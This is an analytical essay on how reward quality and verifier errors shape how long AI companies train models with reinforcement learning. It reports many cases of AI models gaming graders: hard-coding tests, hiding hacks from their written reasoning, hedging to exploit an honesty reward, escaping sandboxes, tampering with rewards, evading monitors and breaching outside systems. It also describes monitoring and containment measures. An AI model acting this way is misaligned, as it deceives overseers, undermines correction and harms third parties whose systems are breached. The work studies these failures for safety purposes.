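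Cursor trained Composer 2 with rewards for coding style and communication as well as correctness. It also penalized long or slow work, with the penalty rising more gradually as a task got longer. During training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times used only the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and sometimes added new rewards to discourage them. The multitask model of pay suggests weakening incentives when a measure leaves out part of the work. Cursor instead widened the measure and kept training, and it reported that performance on held-out tasks rose steadily throughout.

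By May 2026, Cursor's model was solving most of its training problems, which left few groups of attempts with both successes and failures to learn from. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes selecting and creating harder tasks during the run, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In some, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. The synthetic tasks also led to new forms of reward hacking.

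### When other limits replace the KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested directly whether a better reward makes the KL penalty less useful. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using two kinds of reward. The first came from a program that checked the final answer and its format. The second replaced the correctness check with a small language model that was given the right answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

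| Limit on training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the AI judge and no limit, the larger model ended up far worse than it started. The KL penalty prevented this. With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight percentage points and barely changed the larger model's. A company that replaced this judge with this program would therefore have a good commercial reason to drop its KL penalty, as the claim predicts. However, the models were small, and only the 0.5-billion-parameter model's results were averaged over several runs.

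In the last row, another kind of limit helped with both rewards, which complicates the claim. Gradient regularization penalizes the policy when small changes to its parameters would cause large changes in the proxy reward. The training objective becomes the average reward minus γ‖∇J‖², where ∇J is the gradient (the direction and steepness of the fastest increase in reward) and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacks tend to occur at sharp peaks in the reward. In the runs without a limit, for instance, the model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. A small change in formatting can sharply raise the judge's score without changing the answer's quality.

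Unlike a KL penalty, gradient regularization lets a policy move far from its starting point, but it does give up some proxy reward. With the program as the reward, the regularized policy followed the formatting rules slightly less well and answered more questions correctly. In another experiment, on harder mathematics with a rule-based reward, unregularized training raised accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, but accuracy then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With regularization, accuracy reached 16.2%.

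This limit also adds little training time. Each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer. A company could adopt it for profit even with a rule-based reward. However, Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour regions where the reward is flat but wrong. The bias towards long, list-filled answers that survived in reward-model ensembles might be an error of that kind, since a reward that rises gently with length has no sharp peak to avoid.

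Their experiments also suggest that resetting the reference does more than weaken the KL penalty. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries against a learned reward model, resets raised its win rate from 62% to 78%, and no fixed penalty they tried did as well. They attribute this to resets steering training toward flatter regions. ProRL's reset may therefore replace the KL penalty's restraint on training with a different kind.

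A KL penalty can also make a bad reward harder to notice. In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute trained open models on very hard programming tasks with known flaws in the grading. The prompt described the flaws and told the models not to exploit them, but they learned to exploit them with or without a KL penalty. With the penalty, their written reasoning was more likely to leave out the hack. One model's reasoning was misleading about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The researchers' leading explanation is that the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward the original model's style, which describes honest attempts, while the reward changes the code.

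A developer that searches its model's reasoning for signs of hacking might therefore drop the KL penalty even if it distrusts its reward. Leading companies haven't disclosed whether they use KL penalties, so it's unclear how many developers face this choice. Among open models, Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as ones whose developers dropped the penalty, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

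Long training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, studied a 30-billion-parameter model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Developers usually generate answers with one program and calculate updates with another. The two programs use the same parameters, but small numerical differences lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In these experiments the mismatch grew during training, and correcting for it in the update slowed the growth and improved test scores. Tighter clipping of individual tokens, which is supposed to stabilize training, made the mismatch grow faster. A perfect verifier would not fix this problem, so a company might still have to stop training early until its engineers fixed it.

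### Better rewards, cheaper computing or competition

DeepSeek's two stopping points are the best evidence that reward quality affects how long a company trains, and the experiments with a judge and a program suggest why. But a good reward alone doesn't make long training worthwhile. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward barely improved the accuracy of a small Llama model, but it helped much more after the model was further pretrained on mathematical text. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* likewise lists the clean rewards available in mathematics and code as one of three reasons why reinforcement learning now works for reasoning. The other two are that training is more stable and that base models have been good enough since about 2024.

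Reward quality explains less of Cursor's twentyfold increase. Cursor's announcement doesn't mention a better reward, and Cursor used the same pretrained model as before. Cheaper computing can't explain most of the increase either, because computing doesn't become 20 times cheaper in a few months. Cursor must have spent much more on training, used its chips far more efficiently, or both. It is training its next model with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing and a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100 chips.

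Competition probably encouraged this spending, but the evidence is indirect. Cursor prices the fast version of Composer 2.5 below the fast versions of other leading models and compares the model's scores with theirs. A company in that position gains from any training that improves its product before rivals improve theirs. Neither Cursor nor DeepSeek has published figures that separate the effect of competition from other causes.

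Judging from these cases, verifiable rewards most likely made it profitable to train for thousands of steps instead of hundreds, and most of the growth in training since then probably came from spending, engineering and a larger supply of tasks. This fits the earlier reinforcement-learning formula, in which a company with an accurate enough reward trains until its budget runs out, so it can train much harder from one year to the next without improving its reward.

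## Errors that remain when answers can be checked

A program that checks answers can reward bad work in two ways. It can accept a wrong answer, as when a function passes its unit tests but fails on inputs that the tests leave out. It can also correctly apply criteria that omit something the customer needs. A more accurate checker accepts fewer wrong answers, but it can't supply the missing criteria.

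### When reward rises and correctness falls

Suppose a coding model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the verifier tries the function only on lists of positive numbers. The policy writes one of three programs:

- The correct program compares all the numbers and returns the largest.
- The accepted error starts from zero and keeps any larger number it finds. It passes every test, but it returns 0 for a list containing only −5 and −2.
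- The rejected program returns the first number in the list and fails.

The correct program and the accepted error both earn a reward of 1. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze what training does in such cases, using an idealized version of training without random sampling. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, but only p(1 − q) of the answers are correct. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

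p·q′ > (1 − q)·p′,

where q′ and p′ are the rates at which q and p change. The left side is the correctness lost as errors take over a larger share of the accepted answers. The right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers overall.

Two mechanisms determine whether q grows. In the first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, accepted errors contribute more to each update the more common they already are. In the second, leakage, learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also shifts the policy toward accepted errors. For example, a policy might learn that short programs tend to pass, and the program that starts from zero might be the shortest. Leakage can also be negative, shifting the policy away from accepted errors.

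If training can adjust the probability of each of the three programs separately, their equations give a leakage of −1 and a hack bias of 2q. Errors therefore grow as a share of accepted answers only if they already make up more than half of them. The table follows a policy that starts with 20% correct programs, 30% accepted errors and 50% rejected programs.

| Accepted by the verifier | Correct | Accepted errors |
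|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 84% | 28% | 56% |
| 95% | 26% | 69% |
| 99.4% | 14% | 85% |

The reward rises throughout, but correctness peaks at about 28%, when the verifier accepts about 85% of the answers. A company that sells correct code should stop optimizing there or slightly earlier. If the policy had started with 30% correct programs and 20% accepted errors, there would be no reason to stop early, and 85% of its programs would be correct by the time the verifier accepted 99.4%. Whether to stop early can therefore depend on the starting policy, even with the same flawed verifier.

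Real policies can't adjust each answer separately, because all their answers depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues simulated training with shared parameters. Correctness fell from the start when half of the accepted answers were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and rose throughout the recorded training when 10% were wrong.

### Why the training record doesn't reveal the peak

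A company could stop training when correctness peaks if it could measure correctness, but training records only the verifier's decisions. If one company's customers have only positive numbers and another's also have negative ones, the program that starts from zero is correct for the first company and wrong for the second. The verifier rewards it equally in both cases, so both companies' training runs would produce the same outputs, updates and reward curves.

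Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no monitor can determine from the training record alone whether any accepted answers are wrong. Even a developer who knows that some are wrong can't reliably identify them from the record. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. This limit applies to the KL penalty because it depends only on the policy and the verifier's rewards. A company that chooses a penalty or a number of training steps without other evidence is guessing where the peak is.

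However, companies usually have other evidence. An engineer who tries the function on a list of negative numbers learns something the verifier didn't record. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit and use audits to correct training as it runs. Their method calculates which change to the policy would make the audited errors less likely, then removes any part of that change that would slow the growth in acceptance. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so reducing errors without reducing acceptance produces an equal increase in correct answers.

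In one experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and wrong earlier digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a quarter of them.

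These audits were always right, and the task had one obvious hack, so a partial sample could represent the rest well. A commercial run has many kinds of error and may generate millions of answers, so having experts audit a quarter of them would be very expensive. A company needs far fewer audits to find the stopping point. Auditing 400 randomly chosen accepted answers estimates the share that are correct to within about five percentage points. In the table, that share falls from a third in the second row to a seventh in the last, so a company auditing 400 answers at each checkpoint would easily notice the decline.

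### Closing a loophole in the verifier

A company can also fix the verifier, which may remove the reason to stop optimizing. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using logic puzzles about trains. The model is given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the trains and their directions instead of finding a general rule.

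The stricter verifier gives the trains and cars new names before checking the answer. A rule about red cars still works because the colours haven't changed, but a list of the old names fails.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one against the weak verifier and one against the strict verifier. In the run with the weak verifier, the weak and strict scores rose together until about step 250. The weak score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. A company using the weak verifier would have had a reason to stop at step 250, because roughly the second half of its computing would have been wasted, but using the strict verifier removed that reason.

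This fix takes almost no computing, but someone had to devise it, and it works only against answers that depend on particular names. A company can rarely be sure it has found every loophole, so it still needs audits after a repair.

### Random mistakes and errors that a policy can learn

Verifiers also make mistakes that no policy can exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than its frequency. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but training can stall or collapse if the policy learns to produce something that the verifier wrongly rewards.

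The theory of random mistakes uses a single number, J, which equals 1 minus the sum of the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7. Correct answers then earn 0.7 more than wrong ones on average, instead of 1 more, and learning proceeds at roughly 70% of its normal speed. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about which answers are correct, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average.

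Models can learn from very noisy rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate. This tolerance depends on the model, though, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

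Egashira and colleagues tested errors that a policy could learn, using an otherwise accurate verifier that wrongly rewarded answers containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the error. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it because the extra reward was too small.

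The earlier profit model suggests that a noisy verifier can lead a company to train for longer, while an exploitable one makes it stop early. In the model's reinforcement-learning version, suppose that p = α = 1, β = 0.25 and each unit of d costs 0.1, where p is again the price of quality. The most profitable stopping point is then d = 13.5. Random mistakes that halve J double the cost of moving the policy a given distance, because each unit of distance takes twice as many training steps. The best stopping point falls to 9.0, but the company would still pay for about a third more steps in total. If an exploitable error instead doubles β, the stopping point falls to 2.2. These numbers are only illustrative.

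A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how hard a company can train against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a set of mathematics problems on which a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Replacing rules with a judge becomes dangerous when a policy can learn what triggers the judge's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that was easily swayed by phrases introducing an argument, and the policy ended up replying "Thought Process:" about 94% of the time.

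### When a rubric grades the answer

Many valuable tasks have no single right answer for a program to match. Developers can write a rubric for each prompt, have an AI judge decide which criteria an answer meets, and use the share of points earned as the reward. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, three for mentioning a heart attack and two for asking when the pain began. An answer that does only the first two gets a reward of 0.8.

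This approach can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated the two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In some runs the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that made many grading mistakes. In the others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more to run and agreed with stronger judges on about 92% of criteria.

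The researchers then had a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers with the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

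The weak verifier gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left a required statement implicit, or merely discussed the right topic. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

In the medical runs, the best point to stop training also depended on the verifier. On HealthBench, an external test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. A company using the strong verifier could therefore have profited from training longer, provided the value of the extra quality covered the higher grading cost.

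Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak with fewer resources. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. In runs with the weak verifier, by contrast, the verifier's own score kept rising until the end of training or very near it.

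This result is compatible with the proof that training records can't reveal accepted errors. The proof rules out a guarantee, but a measure can still correlate with quality in practice. The measure presumably works because the policy interprets the rubric more accurately than the weak verifier does. If both misinterpret a criterion in the same way, the measure could miss the error.

### What a well-graded rubric leaves out

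Better grading did not fix incomplete rubrics. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, judges using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

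The rubrics encouraged this because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could ramble or mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers that made more factual claims, including more false ones. The same problem occurs in the multitask model of pay, in which a strong incentive for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work.

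HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight rewards answers for including something. A company that used HealthBench to decide when to stop training would have trained to the end, although judges without rubrics thought the answers had become worse. The independent quality measure therefore has to differ from the training reward in what it measures, as well as in who applies it.

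The strong verifier roughly halved the loss in overall quality on medical questions, and on science questions it reduced the loss from 1.65 points to 0.31. However, the judges without rubrics were also AI models, which may give more credit for brevity than patients or doctors would, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each main setting. They suggest adding criteria that penalize specific faults, or updating rubrics during training.

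*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a policy can't rely on a fixed template that satisfies the whole list. This may make the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

If companies can train much harder on work that a program can check, their models should improve faster at that work than at open-ended tasks. How much customers would pay for those gains is less certain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities does. If they are right, further gains on checkable tasks may be worth less to customers than benchmark scores suggest, which would give companies a reason to stop training earlier even with a perfect checker.

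### What a model learns from tasks it can only pass by cheating

An RL environment consists of a task, tools and a grader. Sometimes a mistake in the environment makes the task impossible, for example because a file is missing or a test contradicts the instructions. No honest attempt can then earn a reward, but a hack still might.

The GRPO algorithm described earlier makes such tasks particularly harmful. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at an impossible task and one of them cheats successfully. That attempt has an advantage of 2.65, and each honest failure has an advantage of −0.38. On an ordinary task where six honest attempts and one cheat succeed, the cheat's advantage is 0.38, the same as that of each honest success. The impossible task therefore reinforces cheating seven times as strongly and discourages honest work.

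Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that allow cheating, or that cannot be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. To study the effect, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that a model had hacked in an earlier training run or that a quality review had found to be hackable.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even through harmful actions. In simulated tests, it broke out of its assigned workspace, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. It also gave dangerous advice when that would satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

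This comparison is good evidence that training on hackable environments can cause harmful behaviour on other tasks. But all 80 training environments were flawed, and no company would knowingly choose such a set for a product. The experiment also used another AI model to simulate the results of the model's actions. Because Anthropic trained on all the environments together, the result doesn't show how much impossible tasks add to the effect of tasks that are only hackable. Anthropic also says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misaligned behaviour, and that training designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking.

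In the profit model, a hackable environment makes improvement on its own task less valuable. If the resulting behaviour spreads, it also makes everything else the model does less valuable, so the commercial loss could be much larger than a few wasted training steps. A company whose agents work inside customers' systems would then have a strong reason to remove the flawed environment or undo the training, even if the environment still improved benchmark scores.

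Testing can miss this damage if every test has an honest solution, because the model is then less likely to cheat. Anthropic has since added a pre-release test that uses a deliberately misconfigured security exercise, which cannot be solved within the permitted boundaries.

### Whether policies find errors faster than developers remove them

New reward errors can keep giving developers a reason to use mild optimization only if developers don't fix those errors first. Several results suggest that the errors become harder to fix as models become more capable. When Helff and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 train puzzles, it used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model used none, while a later version with longer reinforcement learning used 13.

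An unchanged verifier can also become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The strong model's mistakes were presumably more convincing. The test didn't involve training, so it doesn't show how quickly a policy would learn to exploit the verifier.

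Errors can also remain after a judge is repaired. Li and colleagues retrained AI judges to reject short strings that had fooled them. This prevented the collapses they had seen in training, but a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges about 9% to 31% of the time.

Anthropic describes the same difficulty in practice. By spring 2026 it was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them, and it says that hacks and misconfigurations had started to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. It later added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. This is unusually direct evidence because it comes from the company doing the repairs. But the backlog grew partly because Anthropic was creating environments so quickly, so we can't conclude from the backlog that smarter policies were the main cause.

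Other results suggest the opposite. In the train puzzles, the full GPT-5 used four shortcuts, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano used 368. Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models understand the task less well, while larger ones use shortcuts mainly when a puzzle is too hard for them. If so, a more capable policy will use fewer shortcuts on a given task, although a company will probably give it harder tasks. In Scale's medical runs, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier at nearly the same rate.

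Some errors also stay harmless. Zhang trained a model on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors inflated the training reward but didn't reduce accuracy on separate tests, and they didn't become more common over 800 steps.

Comparisons between models don't settle the question either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often. Tests by Cursor and tests on the ImpossibleBench benchmark found that they generally do, though in each case one company's models were an exception. Tests on another benchmark, SpecBench, found less hacking among more capable models. The review finds clearer evidence that hacks are becoming more sophisticated, and that models may cheat more severely when a developer blocks easier ways to cheat.

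Developers can also automate finding and fixing these errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing verifiers before training, which means running them on many generated outputs to find ones they wrongly accept. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight known biases in AI judges to see when policies would exploit them. Policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and an AI auditor that hadn't been told about the biases flagged all six runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan in which an automated process repaired nine of eleven hackable coding tasks for $3.60.

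None of these studies measured both how fast a policy finds errors and how fast a developer removes them. For a fixed set of checkable tasks, developers can probably stay ahead, because a repair such as renaming the trains permanently closes a loophole and better models can help find the next one. But as policies solve the old tasks, companies add harder ones with new graders, some of which will contain undiscovered errors. The commercial reason for restraint is therefore likely to return with each new batch of tasks, but companies will often repair the tasks and keep training, stopping only when repair costs more than the extra training is worth.

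## What AI companies did when their rewards failed

After discovering that their rewards had trained models to flatter users or cheat on tasks, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide in 2025 and 2026 how to respond. Each company could train less hard, repair the reward and carry on, or leave the model alone and filter out the bad behaviour before it reached customers. Their choices are evidence of what they thought would be profitable, though lawmakers, reporters and the companies' own safety policies also influenced those decisions.

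### Two failures that reached customers

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and restored the previous version within days. It later said that a new reward based on users' clicks had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results looked good. Afterwards, OpenAI decided that such problems could block a release even when the measurements were favourable. It changed its tests and training methods but announced no general limit on how hard it would train its models.

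Withdrawing the update cost little, but flattery also had consequences that usage figures didn't show. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. They claim that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, confirmed his suicidal thoughts. He died about two weeks before the flattering update came out, so restoring the previous version can't have fixed everything the suit alleges. A company that waits for consequences like these before it stops training will stop far too late.

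Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, tended to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic says it didn't detect this tendency until late in training. It released the model anyway and began building tools to monitor what its models learn during reinforcement learning. Three months later it released Claude 4, which it sold as its best coding model. It reported that the new models took such shortcuts 65% less often on tasks prone to them.

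Buyers could see both failures. A programmer who reads the code will notice a function hard-coded to pass one test. In both cases the company quickly fixed the fault and kept improving the product, as one would expect if customers punish visible reward hacking but keep demanding more capable models.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, and the model had started addressing one on tasks that didn't. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before these behaviors appeared, changed the training environments and continued.

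This was literally early stopping, because Anthropic decided that the model from three days earlier was better than the current one. But it restarted training from that checkpoint, and permanently gave up only the optimization against the faulty rewards. The disclaimers also show how a repair can introduce a new error, since Anthropic had added the honesty reward to improve the model's behaviour and the model learned to hedge.

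Two months later, the backlog of unchecked environments described earlier was a larger problem for the company, because people had to judge each one that the automated review flagged. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The company tries to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rewrote the rules for rewards, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass the new review before being used in training again.

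During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration mistakes. Some flawed environments still got through. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated flags as false alarms, and Anthropic later tightened the criteria for dismissing them.

A company loses much less by freezing changes to its training environments than by halting training. Anthropic lost a month of new tasks, considerable staff time, and, temporarily, the use of the flagged environments. Training less hard would have reduced the gains from the sound environments as well. When a company can identify the faulty tenth of its tasks, removing that tenth is usually better than training less hard on everything, which is probably why Anthropic reports no general reduction in reinforcement learning that spring.

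Anthropic's next pause was a response to security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, partly because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, and it modified the classifier for training so that models wouldn't learn to evade it. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or a newer classifier.

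Anthropic hypothesizes that flawed training environments contributed to these incidents. If so, reward error was a partial cause of the summer pause. Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments supports the hypothesis but does not prove it. But the company resumed most training once it had better containment and monitoring, so security seems to have determined how long the pause lasted.

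Companies' public statements at the time would have been a poor guide to what they were doing. On August 19, just after OpenAI announced a pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a similar one. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own weeks-long pause of higher-risk environments. Other companies may have paused parts of their training without telling anyone.

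### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale.

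OpenAI said it paused training because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had already committed, in its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to pausing development if a model reached that level. The pause therefore reflects that commitment at least as much as a judgment that more training would be unprofitable. Fortune adds that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

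Reward errors also contributed to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the main model involved. During that run, attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common, and training then reinforced the behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks accounted for much of the misbehaviour.

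OpenAI responded partly by repairing its rewards. It is expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An honest attempt at an impossible task can now earn some reward, which changes what the model learns from it.

OpenAI says that the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gives no total. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference, or running the model, takes most of the time in many reinforcement learning runs. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, with a cost of 0.1 for each unit of distance from the starting policy, a 20% higher cost moves the most profitable stopping point from 13.5 to 12.4, so the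 company would train about 8% less. This illustration assumes that the 20% increase applies to the whole cost of training. It suggests that monitoring modestly reduces how much OpenAI would train, and that a better reward wouldn't remove this effect as long as OpenAI still needed the monitoring.

OpenAI also measured how much its product software reduces bad behavior that a model has learned. The system prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the evaluation by more than a hundredfold. This weakens the commercial case for training less, because a company that can suppress most of the damage before customers encounter it loses fewer sales from a faulty reward. Its researchers still have to work with the model without those restraints.

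The two-week pause ended before OpenAI announced it, and the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just over two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI said on August 26 that its largest run was still on hold, and a second pause interrupted training a month later.

That second pause was about security. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the existing reward had correctly penalized the behaviour. Abandoning the model was a harsher step than any that OpenAI or Anthropic reported taking over a reward error.

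*OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) adds that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. By October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how frontier training would resume with stronger defences, including offline environments that its own models had tried to break out of. It is unclear whether this included the run on hold since August.

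### What security cost, compared with reward errors

Security concerns prompted the largest sacrifices. Starting in early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic reported no comparable response to the reward hacking it found in February.

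By late October, Anthropic had decided to postpone the start of pretraining for its next model to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment work. On November 30 it announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 filing, before selling shares to the public. In that filing, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

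Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point with pride in an essay quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. The Tech Trenches commentary questions whether the delay cost much. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule, its products kept coming out, and its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay was widely reported. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

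Neither view supports the idea that faulty rewards make restraint profitable. Anthropic held back at a commercial loss if Amodei is right, and hardly held back at all if the sceptic is. The delay also concerned pretraining, which doesn't use the kinds of reward discussed here.

A company could lose more from such sacrifices if its competitors don't slow down too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with a rival that was speeding up. A company that stops for security while its rewards still work gives up real improvements that a rival can make. It would not have this problem if it stopped because its own model was getting worse, since a rival that continued would only damage its own product.

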